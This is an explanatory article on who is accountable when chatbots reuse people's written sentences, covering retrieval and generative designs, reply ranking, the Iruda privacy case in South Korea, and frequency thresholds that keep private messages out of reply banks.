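# Accountability for chatbot replies taken from real people's words

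## Selecting a reply and composing one

Some chatbots reply by selecting an existing sentence, usually one that a person once wrote to someone else. Others compose a new sentence. The difference matters when a reply insults someone, reveals a private fact or misleads the user, because a copied sentence has an author outside the system, while a composed one seems at first to have none.

*Retrieve and Refine* (Weston, Dinan and Miller, 2018) compares several systems' replies to the same conversations. In one conversation, a speaker says, "nice, i don't think i have ever left ohio." A system that copies its replies answered with a stored sentence, "i am from mississippi. just moved back here from austin texas." A system that composes its replies answered, "i am sorry. i am so scared of twins." A third system rewrote the stored sentence to say that the speaker was from Tennessee and had "just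 moved here from austin texas."

Only the copied reply leads back to a particular person. A crowdworker typed it in another conversation while acting out an assigned character, so the move from Austin may never have happened. Had the researchers stocked the system with real messages, the copy would have passed on a true fact about a stranger, and the rewritten version would have passed on half of that fact and falsified the rest. (The remark about twins reflects the weakness of small models in 2018. Current generative models rarely go wrong in that way.)

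### Three designs

A retrieval chatbot stores a collection of sentences, its reply bank R. It takes some or all of them as candidates, gives each candidate y a score s(x, y) for how well it fits the context x (the conversation so far), and sends one that scores high. The simplest retrieval chatbot sends whichever y in R has the highest score. The original speaker is the person who first wrote that sentence. In their survey *Open-domain Dialogue Generation*, Kann, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) point out that such replies are generally fluent because they come from human conversations. However, the chatbot has few suitable replies on a topic its bank does not cover.

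A generative model composes its reply word by word. Training on a large body of text gives it, for any context, a probability for each possible next word. It picks a word, adds it to the reply and repeats the step until it picks a marker for the end. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here y can be any string of words at all, and R has dropped out.

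The third design combines the two. The system retrieves some text and places it in the generative model's input next to the context, and the model writes its answer from both. This is now usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a hybrid architecture. The retrieved text may be a line of conversation, as in the Mississippi example, or a passage from a document. Roller, Dinan and colleagues tried both in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), with earlier human replies in one version and sentences from Wikipedia in the other.

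The first two designs can use the same raw material. Roller and colleagues note that a retrieval chatbot typically treats every response in its training data as a candidate, so one collection of human conversations can serve as a reply bank or as training text for a generative model.

### Chatbots built from other people's lines

The earliest chatbots used neither method. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, matched keywords against hand-written rules to imitate a therapist. *Chitchat/Open-Domain Dialogue*, a university lecture by Dušek, Lango and colleagues (2025), dates the first retrieval systems to the 1990s and 2000s.

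The best known of these is Cleverbot, which grew out of an idea the British programmer Rollo Carpenter had in 1982. He put it online as Jabberwacky in 1996 (some accounts give 1997) and renamed it Cleverbot in 2006. *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), by Existor, the company behind the bot, explains how it works by starting with an empty database. The first visitor types "hello". The program stores the word and, having nothing else to send, sends it back. The visitor types "how are you?", and the program now holds two sentences and a record that the second can follow the first. By early 2016 Cleverbot was choosing its replies from 279 million stored exchanges, about 3 to 4% of all it had taken in, and visitors were adding 4 to 7 million a day.

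Cleverbot's visitors wrote its replies for one another. At a Turing-test competition in 2011, where people judged whether they were typing to a human or a machine, 59% of them took Cleverbot for a human. Carpenter called the system "a conversational Wikipedia", according to Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*. Unlike Wikipedia's editors, though, someone joking with a chatbot may not know that they are writing for other readers.

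XiaoIce, a mainly Chinese-language chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2014, both retrieved and generated replies. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) describes three sources of candidate replies. The first was a database of message-and-reply pairs from social networks, forums and the bot's own chats. The second was a database of sentences from public lectures and news quotations, whose authors were known. The third was a generative model trained on the first database. A ranking program scored all the candidates together. By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. Users had typed some of those lines, but others were presumably the bot's own earlier output, so a retrieved reply might have no human author.

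Selecting a reply still worked much better than composing one when each method was used alone. XiaoIce's builders had judges rate replies from 0 to 2, and retrieval alone averaged 0.87, the generative model alone 0.40, and the two combined 1.09.

Generative chatbots overtook retrieval chatbots around 2020, and the change is visible in the experiments of Roller and colleagues. They first had each system talk to a copy of itself and asked people which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. The retrieval chatbot beat the generative model by 67 to 33. They then required the generative model to write at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply and had people chat with the systems themselves. This time the generative model won by 71 to 29. Because both the length rule and the test method had changed, the swing does not measure the effect of length alone. But in a separate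 comparison that changed only the length rule, people preferred the longer replies of a bigger generative model by 83 to 17. A good part of retrieval's lead apparently came from using replies written by people, who write fuller sentences than those generative models produced by default.

Some developers kept selection as the main method because it gave them control. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) describes a system that selected most of its replies and used a generative model only when selection failed. The developers could steer selection just by managing the candidate replies. From 2022, large language models (very large generative models that developers train further to follow instructions) took over open conversation almost entirely.

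### Where selection survives

Suggested replies are the most familiar feature that still selects a reply rather than composing one. A message asks "How are you?", and the mail program offers "I'm good", "I'm ok" and "Not great". *Model-Based Simulation for Optimising Smart Reply* (Towle and Zhou, 2023) lists Gmail, Outlook, Microsoft Teams and LinkedIn among the services that offer them, and reports that the mainstream method retrieves from a fixed set of responses. A fixed set keeps the output under control and lets the system do much of the computing in advance. Generated suggestions are starting to appear too. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) introduces an email tool in which the user taps a sentence of the incoming message and an AI model proposes an answer to it.

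Customer-service staff and bots still send stock answers to common questions. Some health chatbots follow scripts their makers approved in advance. In some museums, visitors can ask a question aloud and see one of the video answers that a Holocaust survivor recorded for this purpose. Dušek and colleagues consider hybrid systems still useful when they use scripted rules for sensitive questions and retrieval for jokes and trivia.

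In most of these surviving uses, unlike with Cleverbot, somebody wrote, recorded or approved the sentences knowing that a machine would send them to strangers. Iruda, a South Korean chatbot, took replies from private messages that people had written without knowing they would be used this way.

### Six parties and three questions

A reply can involve six parties:

- the original speaker, who wrote the sentence the system reuses;
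- the data collector, who gathered that sentence along with many others;
- the developer, who built the system out of the collection;
- the operator, the company or body that runs the system and offers it to users;
- the user, who receives the reply;
- any third person whom the sentence mentions.

A reused line can also expose someone who didn't write it. In the conversations of Weston and colleagues, one crowdworker wrote, "my dad is a construction worker so he works really late nights". If this described a real father, a chatbot that reused the line would reveal to strangers when he was away from home, even though he took no part in the conversation.

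Sometimes different organizations fill the roles. Roller and colleagues, at Facebook, trained their models on 1.5 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit that a third party, pushshift.io, had collected. Existor collected Cleverbot's data, developed the bot and operated it, while its users were also original speakers. It also advertised the conversations to outsiders for machine-learning projects, which could bring in other developers the visitors had never heard of. Suggested replies make the roles less distinct in a different way, because a user who taps "Not great" sends it under their own name and becomes its speaker.

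Accountability for a reply then comes down to three questions.

Who is responsible for such a reply? The original speaker wrote the words, but to someone else and in another context. The developer and the operator set up the system that delivered them, but did not choose each reply. Cleverbot's maker warns in the App Store that the bot may produce things users find inappropriate, and tells them to use it "with discretion and at your own risk." This shifts responsibility to the user, who had the least influence over what the reply bank contained.

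A reply can expose information about the original speaker or about a third person. If the system stores its chats, a current user can become the original speaker of a later reply. Dev (2022), in *Privacy and Respectful Discourse in AI Chatbots*, analysed 37 conversation logs from Cleverbot and traced how the relationship that develops in a chat leads people to disclose things about themselves.

Developers and operators who use a reply bank can inspect its sentences for harm before anybody chats, and Kann and colleagues call retrieval systems relatively safe for this reason. But inspection can miss harmful replies, because a harmless-looking sentence such as "Yes, go ahead" may be a dreadful answer to some questions. A generative model has no finite list of replies to inspect, so its developers have to shape what it tends to write, check each reply as it appears, or do both. They often check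 replies with a safety classifier, a model that labels a message or reply as acceptable or harmful.

Progress on one of these questions can leave the others unresolved. XiaoIce's builders removed from their bank any pairs that contained personally identifying information. That protects the people in the data, but it doesn't settle who should be held accountable when an anonymous sentence hurts the person who receives it.

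### Composed replies that are copies

A system's design alone does not show whether a given reply is a copy. Even a system that composes its replies can repeat people's words, because a generative model can reproduce passages of its training text word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. Extraction means getting a model to reproduce such passages, and a regurgitation audit measures how much text it reproduces.

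There are hints of the problem even in the small models of 2018. Weston and colleagues measured how many words each reply shared with the sentence that their retrieval system had picked for the same context. The purely generative model never received that sentence, yet 3% of its replies overlapped with it by more than 80%. Both systems had learned from the same conversations, so it is unclear from this figure whether those replies were remembered lines or stock phrases that anybody might produce. For the rewriting system that people found most engaging, 53% of replies overlapped that much, and all of them were exact copies because the researchers had added a rule that restored the stored sentence whenever the model's version shared more than 60% of its words with it.

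Conversely, a generative network can be used to select replies rather than compose them. *A comprehensive study of on-device NLP applications* (2024) recounts that Gmail's first suggested replies, in 2016, came from a generative network, but the system searched for the best reply only within a precomputed set of valid responses. In the notation above, it looked for the y in a fixed R with the highest p(y | x).

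By 2016 Existor had trained a small generative network on 7.5 million rows of Cleverbot's English conversations. Visitors' lines, which Cleverbot had selected from as replies, became training text for a network that could compose new ones. When a tester correctly told the network "you are a rnn" (a recurrent neural network), its second most probable reply was "my name is cleverbot." Someone reading that reply on a screen can't tell whether the network composed it or repeated it, because checking requires access to the training rows to search for the line.

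## How a retrieval chatbot chooses a human sentence

Before a retrieval chatbot can reply, its developers have to collect conversations, clean them and index them in a reply bank that a program can search in a fraction of a second.

### Building the bank

Developers start with pairs, each made up of a context and a person's reply to it. Every message after the first counts as a reply to what came before it, so a chat of six messages gives five pairs. Developers rarely lack pairs. *Conversational Contextual Cues* (2016) drew on 2.1 billion Reddit comments, and *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* reports that the bot's chats with users had produced more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018.

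Cleaning removes some pairs and may change others. XiaoIce's builders deleted pairs with spelling mistakes, garbled text or inappropriate content, and kept only replies that suited the bot's character, which had a fixed age, gender and set of interests. Manzoor and Jannach (2021), in *Generation-based vs. Retrieval-based Conversational Recommendation*, built a film-recommending chatbot from conversations between crowdworkers. They replaced the film titles with placeholders so that the system could insert its own recommendations, which means a user could receive a worker's praise for one film as praise for another.

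The index makes the bank searchable. A keyword index lists which sentences contain which words, but it can miss a good reply that shares no words with the message it answers. A vector index stores each sentence with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Penha and Hauff (2022) compared the two approaches on information-seeking conversations in *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues*. Vector search did better, provided they had trained it on conversations of the same sort.

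Systems also differ in what they search for. Manzoor and Jannach's chatbot finds the five past messages most similar to the user's latest one and takes the replies that followed them as candidates. Other systems compare the context with the stored sentences directly, so they can use a sentence without a record of what it answered, or whether it answered anything. Lan, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Dense Retrieval for Dialogue Response Selection*, added to their bank 3.75 million single sentences from a Chinese social site, with no record of anyone having used them as replies. The average rating of the system's replies rose only from 3.15 to 3.24 out of 5, but 84.2% of the replies it chose came from the added sentences.

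### Scoring the candidates

The usual scoring method relies on encoders, neural networks that turn a text into a vector (a list of numbers, often several hundred long). One encoder, f, processes the context c. Another, g, processes the candidate reply r. The score is

s(c, r) = f(c) · g(r)

where the dot means multiplying the first number of one vector by the first of the other, the second by the second and so on, and adding up the results. Because g(r) does not depend on the context, the developers can compute it for the whole bank in advance. When a message arrives, the system computes only f(c) and compares it with the stored vectors.

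The encoders learn from the collected pairs. For each context, training presents the reply that a person actually gave, r⁺, among other replies r₁, r₂, … taken from elsewhere in the data, and adjusts both networks to reduce

L = −log [ exp s(c, r⁺) / Σⱼ exp s(c, rⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all the replies on offer, including r⁺. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the actual reply, so reducing L means raising the score of that reply relative to the others. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, found that more wrong replies made for better training. With 31 of them per context, the model later picked the actual reply out of 20 candidates 81.0% of the time, and with 511 it did so 83.3% of the time.

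The weakness of separate encoders is that f has to summarise the context without any information about the reply. A joint encoder processes the context and reply as one sequence, so each word of the reply can affect how the network represents each word of the context. Its score is s(c, r) = w · h(c, r), where h is the vector for the combined text and w is a learned set of weights. No part of this score can be computed in advance, so every new context requires a full run of the network for every candidate.

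Humeau and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and speed on chats between crowdworkers playing assigned characters. Their best separate encoders picked the actual reply from 20 candidates in 84.8% of cases, and their best joint encoder did so in 87.9%. The separate encoders took 22 milliseconds to score 100,000 candidates on a graphics processor. They estimated that the joint encoder would take 266 seconds, about 12,000 times as long.

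The poly-encoder, which they introduced in the same paper, is a compromise. It represents the context with several vectors f₁(c), …, fₘ(c) instead of one, and the candidate's stored vector determines how much each of them counts:

s(c, r) = [ Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(c) ] · g(r), where the weights wᵢ are larger for those fᵢ(c) that match g(r) better.

With 360 context vectors it reached 86.8% and took 88 milliseconds.

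The more common solution is to use both methods in turn. A fast search over the whole bank produces a shortlist, and a slower model ranks only that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example in which a keyword search fetches 100 texts and a joint encoder keeps the best ten. Penha and Hauff note that if the first search misses every suitable reply, even a perfect second model can't recover. This problem doesn't show up in standard tests because they typically offer about ten candidates, including the actual reply. A bank made from one public collection of Reddit conversations would hold 3.7 billion candidates.

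A slower second step does not always help more than a faster one. In tests by Lan and colleagues, human judges rated an enriched keyword search 2.12 out of 5 on its own, 2.80 when a joint encoder ranked its shortlist, and 2.92 when the much faster poly-encoder did. Large language models can now do the second ranking too, with mixed results in document search. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) reports that such a model raised a ranking-quality score from 22.3 to 35.1 on searches that required reasoning, but that on ordinary searches by meaning, the best two-step arrangement scored 60.3, compared with 63.1 for the first step alone.

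### A worked example

Suppose a user writes, "I've just found out I have type 1 diabetes. I'm scared of the injections." The bank holds four candidate replies. The numbers here are invented, and the vectors have two entries instead of hundreds. The context vector f(c) is (2, 1).

| Candidate | g(r) | First score, f(c) · g(r) | Joint encoder's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've had it since I was nine. You get used to the needles." | (1.5, 1.2) | 4.2 | 2.9 |
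| "Cut out sugar and you won't need the insulin." | (1.8, 0.1) | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| "That sounds hard. How are you feeling today?" | (0.9, 1.6) | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| "We're painting the kitchen on Saturday." | (−0.5, 0.3) | −0.7 | not scored |

The first candidate's score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.2 = 4.2. The fast search keeps the top three candidates and drops the one about the kitchen. The joint encoder then rescores the three, and the fraction in the training formula turns its scores into probabilities: 56% for the sentence about the needles, 31% for the question and 13% for the sentence about the sugar. The system sends the sentence about the needles because it has the highest probability.

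A stored sentence in which the writer mentions having diabetes fits very well as a reply to a user who has the disease. It is false when the chatbot says it, though the person who first wrote it may have been telling the truth. The chatbot appears to be a fellow patient, and the user might ask how it coped at school. A stored sentence about growing up in Madrid would cause the same problem in a conversation about home towns. The personal detail probably helps such a sentence get chosen, because it ties the reply closely to this conversation, while a vaguer reply would suit many others equally well.

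The advice about sugar is worse, because a person with type 1 diabetes who stops taking insulin can die. It still came second in the fast search. If the bank hadn't included the sentence about the needles, a system with only separate encoders would have sent the advice about sugar.

### What the score measures

A high score means that a person would plausibly have written this sentence next. In training and in most tests, the right answer is whatever someone did write next, which is a strict standard. *Real-time short-response selection for spoken dialogue systems* (Ohnaka, Onishi and Yoshino, 2026) describes a system that picks a short spoken reply, such as "I see", to fill the pause while a language model composes the main answer. The system chose the same words as the person in the recording 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for chance, though some of its other choices would presumably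 have worked just as well.

The score does not measure whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence that people often write in a given situation will outscore a true one that they rarely write. It does not measure safety either, so the chatbot can choose an unsafe sentence unless its developers account for safety when they clean the data, design the ranking or add a separate check on the candidates.

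The formula also doesn't record whether the author of r agreed to its reuse, because f(c) represents the context and g(r) represents the reply. *Conversational Contextual Cues* did give its ranker information about the author, using the user's other comments, but it did so to predict that user's next message more accurately.

The word "I" in a stored sentence originally referred to the person typing, but in the chatbot's reply it refers to nobody, or to a character the developers made up. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, asked people whether a machine could truthfully say each of about 900 lines, most of them from collections that developers use to build dialogue systems. The raters judged that a machine could not truthfully say about 20% of the Reddit comments, about 30% of the lines from one set of crowdworkers' small talk, and roughly half of the sentences in which crowdworkers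 had described invented characters. They accepted almost every line about tasks such as booking a restaurant. These figures are rough because they rest on about 100 lines per source and about four ratings per question, but they suggest that the problem depends heavily on the kind of talk in the bank.

Replies in a bank written by many people also contradict each other. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and Brockett, 2016) shows the same problem in a generative model trained on Twitter conversations, which gave its home as Los Angeles in one reply and Madrid in another. A retrieval chatbot can do this when it takes its answers from two people. XiaoIce's character filter reduces such contradictions, but making a reply consistent with an invented 18-year-old doesn't make it any truer.

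### Written and generated candidates in one pool

A selector can rank any sentence, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues (2022), in *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World*, proposed using this in health counselling, where a fixed script is safe but soon becomes repetitive. Their example is a chatbot that helps people stop smoking.

Experts divide the conversation into stages and write sentences for each one, such as "How many cigarettes do you usually smoke in a day?" A keyword search picks the most relevant of the current stage's sentences. Three generative models also write candidates, and their input includes the experts' sentences so that they imitate the style. A filter removes harmful text from the generated candidates, and then one selector ranks everything that is left. Fixed rules can exclude the generated candidates at certain points, such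 as when the conversation moves to a new stage.

Başar and colleagues had not yet tested the design on users, but they considered how it might fail. If the generative models write badly, the selector doesn't choose their sentences and the chatbot uses its script instead. If the selector fails, its choices become arbitrary, and they suggest that the chatbot could then turn into its scripted version. That seems optimistic, because an arbitrary choice from a mixed pool will often be a generated sentence, and only the filter could keep a bad one from reaching the user. The worst case, in their view, is that both parts fail, with a risk of harm that could be intolerable in health care.

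Some later work in the same field stopped using sentences written by people. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot on 106 smokers. The chatbot composed every reply, and a second model checked each one. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Most had qualified for the study by reporting low confidence, so part of the rise may be a return towards their usual level.

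### The choices people make

People do much of the selection in advance, even if it looks automatic. They decide whose sentences go into the bank of possible replies: small talk invented by crowdworkers, strangers' public comments, experts' scripts, or users' own chats. They also decide which of those sentences to delete.

People then decide which candidates the ranker favors. Manzoor and Jannach wrote the rule themselves. If at least two of the five candidates mention a film, the chatbot sends the shortest of those. The developers of *Athena 2.0* (2023), a chatbot for open conversation, had people rank candidates and trained the ranker on their preferences. XiaoIce's builders used labels from 0 to 2 that depended partly on whether a reply would keep the user talking. In one of their examples, where the user has a stomach ache, "Have you been drinking hot water?" was labeled 1 and "Come and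 talk to me, just distract yourself" was labeled 2. *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics* (2025) describes a system designed to learn particular things about its users while they chat about subjects they enjoy. A language model evaluates the candidates, and those that serve this aim get priority as long as they don't seem abrupt.

The last decision is what to send when no candidate fits. One candidate always has the highest score, even if all of them are bad. Feng, Mehri and colleagues (2020), in *None of the Above*, removed the actual reply from half of their candidate sets and tried to detect which ones. Using a minimum score gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small extra model that used all the candidates' scores reached 80%.

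When the system rejects every candidate, it uses a reply that somebody prepared for the purpose. Athena usually opens a new topic. XiaoIce's builders considered "I don't know" too bland and had the bot say things like "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" The higher the developers set the minimum score for a candidate, the more often users see these stock replies and the less often they see sentences that somebody wrote about something else.

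## How private messages leak from a reply bank

A retrieval chatbot can reveal private information even when nobody attacks it and the user doesn't know the information is stored. It can send any sentence in its reply bank, so if one contains someone's address, the chatbot gives out the address whenever that sentence ranks highest.

Suppose a woman texted her boyfriend her bank account number so he could pay his share of a dinner, and the message ended up in a reply bank. A stranger jokes to the chatbot, "I owe you for lunch. What's your account number?" Few stored sentences will fit this better than one containing an account number. Private sentences can therefore come up more often than their share of the bank would suggest.

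Extracting a private passage from a generative model often takes some work, but a retrieval chatbot sends a stored sentence whole, and will probably send it again to the next user who asks the same thing. An address in a bank of private messages is probably real, unlike one in a bank that crowdworkers wrote in character.

### The Iruda case

Iruda, also written Lee Luda, was a chatbot that played a 20-year-old student. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, released it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, and it drew more than 750,000 users within a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

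Iruda's replies came from two older Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. People gave these apps their conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service, to get an analysis of the relationship, such as how much affection the messages showed. Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from about 600,000 users, to train the algorithms that scored Iruda's possible replies. It also used the conversations to build a reply bank of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. Iruda answered by selecting a message from this bank, so something a woman had written in a private conversation could reach a stranger word for word.

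Kim points out in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that Scatter Lab did not get consent from the other person in each conversation. If a man submitted his chats with his girlfriend, her messages could in principle have entered the reply bank even if she had never opened the app.

Complaints began within weeks. Kim reports that Iruda gave names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers. According to Choi in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*, users of Science of Love protested that their chats had leaked, and the company replied that it had de-identified all its training data. Choi puts the total number of conversations at 70 million by early January, so even very rare leaks would add up. If that means 70 million replies, and one in a million contained a stranger's address, Iruda would have given out addresses about 70 times. Scatter Lab suspended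 the service on 12 January 2021, amid complaints about privacy and offensive remarks.

How much private information Iruda revealed is disputed. In an interview that August for *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021), the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, said that the company had removed all letters and numbers from the database beforehand, and that 19 of the roughly 20 controversial screenshots were either manipulated or masked. He presumably meant Latin letters, since removing Korean ones would have emptied the reply bank. Such a filter would delete an account number written in digits but not a name or street written in Korean.

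The company's account is hard to reconcile with the findings of the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator. The commission found that Scatter Lab had trained its algorithms without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages. Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, adds that the commission also objected to the reply bank because the company had not pseudonymised its messages, which would have meant removing or replacing identifying details so that nobody could tell whom the messages concerned without additional information. The reports of leaked names and addresses are therefore credible, but those of leaked account numbers are less certain.

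Other messages leaked through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rather than through the chatbot. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab kept 1,431 KakaoTalk messages there along with AI models. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, and revealed people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers.

The commission announced its decision on 28 April 2021. The apps' privacy policies had listed "new service development" among the purposes of collecting data, and the company had treated logging in as agreement. The commission did not accept this as valid consent. Park explains its reasoning that users could not have foreseen Iruda from those words, and could not be assumed to have agreed to a service that might show their conversations to other people. The second objection applies most strongly to the reply bank, which existed to show people's messages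 to strangers.

The commission found eight violations. Scatter Lab had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). It had also processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent and kept the data of users who had closed their accounts, as Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The penalties were a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine. They totaled 103.3 million won (then about $92,900), or 172 won (about 15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 users. The commission's chairman said that even the experts had disagreed about the case.

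The users' own lawsuit took much longer. Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reports that 286 people had applied to join it by 21 January 2021. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won (roughly $290) each in damages. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the company's defences that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot counted as scientific research, which would have made consent unnecessary.

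If all 286 early applicants had received the maximum, the total would have been about 114 million won, slightly more than the regulator's penalties. The same maximum for each of the 600,000 users would have totaled 240 billion won. Scatter Lab appealed (MLex, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*), and the appeal court does not seem to have ruled yet.

### Why removing names is not enough

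The messages on GitHub contained no surnames, but the commission concluded that they included information someone could use to identify people. The Future of Privacy Forum says the place names in the messages left out districts and neighbourhoods, while Jo and Park, who both write from South Korea, say the names included them. The Korean accounts are more likely to be right, and the difference matters because a neighbourhood narrows a search far more than a city does.

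Take an invented message from a bank like Iruda's: "I'm on nights at the animal hospital in Mangwon-dong all week." It contains no personal name. Suppose that 20,000 people live in this part of Seoul and that the writer is one of them. Everyone in the bank is a woman in her twenties, which might describe one resident in 14. If one in 200 of those women works at an animal hospital, and one in five of the hospital's staff works nights, the expected number of people who fit is

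20,000 × 1/14 × 1/200 × 1/5 ≈ 1.4

Choosing only women in their twenties, to give Iruda a consistent character, already partly narrowed down who could have written a message. Someone who already knows the writer doesn't need to work out how many women fit the details. A former boyfriend might recognise her from the hospital alone and learn that she is out every night this week.

Park considers it very hard in practice to find and remove every personal detail in free text. A program has to work out whether "Grace" or "Will" is a name, and people misspell names, shorten them and use nicknames. In a large bank, even a small error rate leaves many details behind. If 1% of 100 million messages contained an identifying detail and a filter caught 99.9% of those, 1,000 would remain. Checking all 100 million by hand, at five seconds a message, would take one person about 70 working years.

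### Keeping only what many people wrote

Google also built suggested replies from private email, but it avoided most of this risk by restricting what could enter the bank. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the process. A program first replaced names, phone numbers, email addresses and infrequent words with placeholders. The developers then kept only the most frequent of the resulting sentences, a few million in all, and grouped them by meaning, such as thanking or apologising. Finally, human raters checked that the leading sentences in each group belonged there.

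Google's ranking network also learned from rare sentences, but it could not suggest them. Scatter Lab also had one collection for training and another for replies, but it selected replies by the writer's age and sex, whereas Google selected them by how common the sentence was. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) later described a method that matched the quality of the original ranking with a small fraction of the computation. Changing the ranking method matters much less for privacy than changing what the bank contains.

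The raters judged meaning rather than privacy, so the placeholders and the preference for common sentences were the original speakers' main protection. The user's choice of whether to send a suggestion did not protect the speakers, because a user would see any stranger's address in it before deciding.

Kannan and colleagues do not give a cut-off for how common a sentence had to be. A simple version of such a rule counts the different people who wrote each sentence r, calls that number d(r), and keeps r only if

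d(r) ≥ k

for some chosen threshold k. The following table applies the rule with k = 50 to a bank of private chats. The counts are invented.

| Sentence | Times sent | Different writers, d(r) | Kept at k = 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm on my way." | 90,000 | 61,000 | yes |
| "I'm so stressed about my exams." | 2,100 | 1,700 | yes |
| "Leave me alone." | 5,400 | 4,800 | yes |
| "Training's at Coach Reed's house tonight." | 75 | 18 | no |
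| "I'm at 14 Mill Lane, the blue door." | 120 | 1 | no |
| "I've had it since I was nine. You get used to the needles." | 1 | 1 | no |

The rule protects original speakers by hiding each of them among others. Someone who reads "I'm so stressed about my exams" and knows only that one of 1,700 people wrote it has almost no chance of guessing which. At the threshold, the chance would be 1 in 50. Privacy researchers call the general idea k-anonymity, which means that each record has to look the same as at least k − 1 others. The rule doesn't depend on recognising names or addresses, so it also removes the message about the animal hospital, which a name filter would miss.

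A rule that keeps only common replies in the bank has to count the people who sent a reply rather than the messages. A woman at Mill Lane has sent her address 120 times, to friends and delivery drivers, so a rule that required 50 messages would have kept her address.

The sentence about Coach Reed is harder to deal with. Eighteen members of a team wrote it, so a threshold of 10 would have let it through, revealing to strangers where the team trains. The threshold has to be larger than any group whose members are likely to write the same private thing, and no number guarantees that. If 500 people forward a message containing someone's phone number, it passes at k = 50 but harms that person just as much. So it makes sense to combine the threshold with placeholders, as Google did. Placeholders also save some sentences that would otherwise be too rare, because "Thanks, Anna" and "Thanks, Ben"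 become the same sentence.

A threshold also does not remove unpleasant replies. Kannan and colleagues give "Leave me alone" as an example of a reply that may be common in people's email but is unsuitable as a suggestion.

The threshold also makes the bank less varied. In a sample of 10 million short replies, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% occurred only once. Even the mildest threshold, k = 2, would remove all of these. Some would recur in a larger collection, but longer sentences repeat less often than short ones, so a bank of chatty messages could lose a greater share.

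The rule also tends to remove the best replies, because the details that make a reply fit a particular conversation often come from only one writer. The sentence about the needles was the closest fit in the bank for the user who had just found out about their diabetes, but only one person wrote it. Under the threshold, the chatbot would have to send something like "That sounds hard", which thousands of people have written about all kinds of problems.

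This drawback is small for email, where people often need only to accept, decline or say thank you. Smart Reply produced about 12,900 different suggestions a day, of which users chose 4,115. The suggestions fell into 376 groups by meaning. A chatbot meant to be a friend would soon sound repetitive with so few replies, which gave Scatter Lab a commercial reason to want a bank of 100 million.

### Sending only what nobody wrote

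Scatter Lab's remedy was to stop Iruda from reusing people's sentences, whereas Google's was to limit Smart Reply to sentences that many people had written. In the August 2021 interview, Kim Jong-youn told Chea that the company was training the new Iruda to use only "completely new sentences" that were absent from the database. If the database contained "I'm still doing this", for example, Iruda might say "I'm working hard". Kim also said that the company was asking Science of Love users for consent again, but this doesn't show whether the people they had been chatting with agreed.

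Iruda 2.0 came out on 27 October 2022. It used a generative model instead of the earlier retrieval model, as Shin confirms in *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab*. According to Lee, in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, Scatter Lab blocked human-written sentences from the output and pseudonymised the personal information in the training data.

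Blocking sentences that people have written protects some privacy, because nobody's exact words reach a stranger. People can be ashamed of their words, or recognisable by them, even when the content is harmless. But the test compares only wording, so it can miss a private fact that has been reworded. Suppose the database contains "I'm on nights at the animal hospital in Mangwon-dong all week", and the model composes "This week I'm doing the late shift at a vet's in Mangwon-dong." The new sentence passes because it isn't in the database, but it still reveals where the writer works and when she is out. The test also blocks "I'm on my way", which identifies nobody, because thousands of people have written it.

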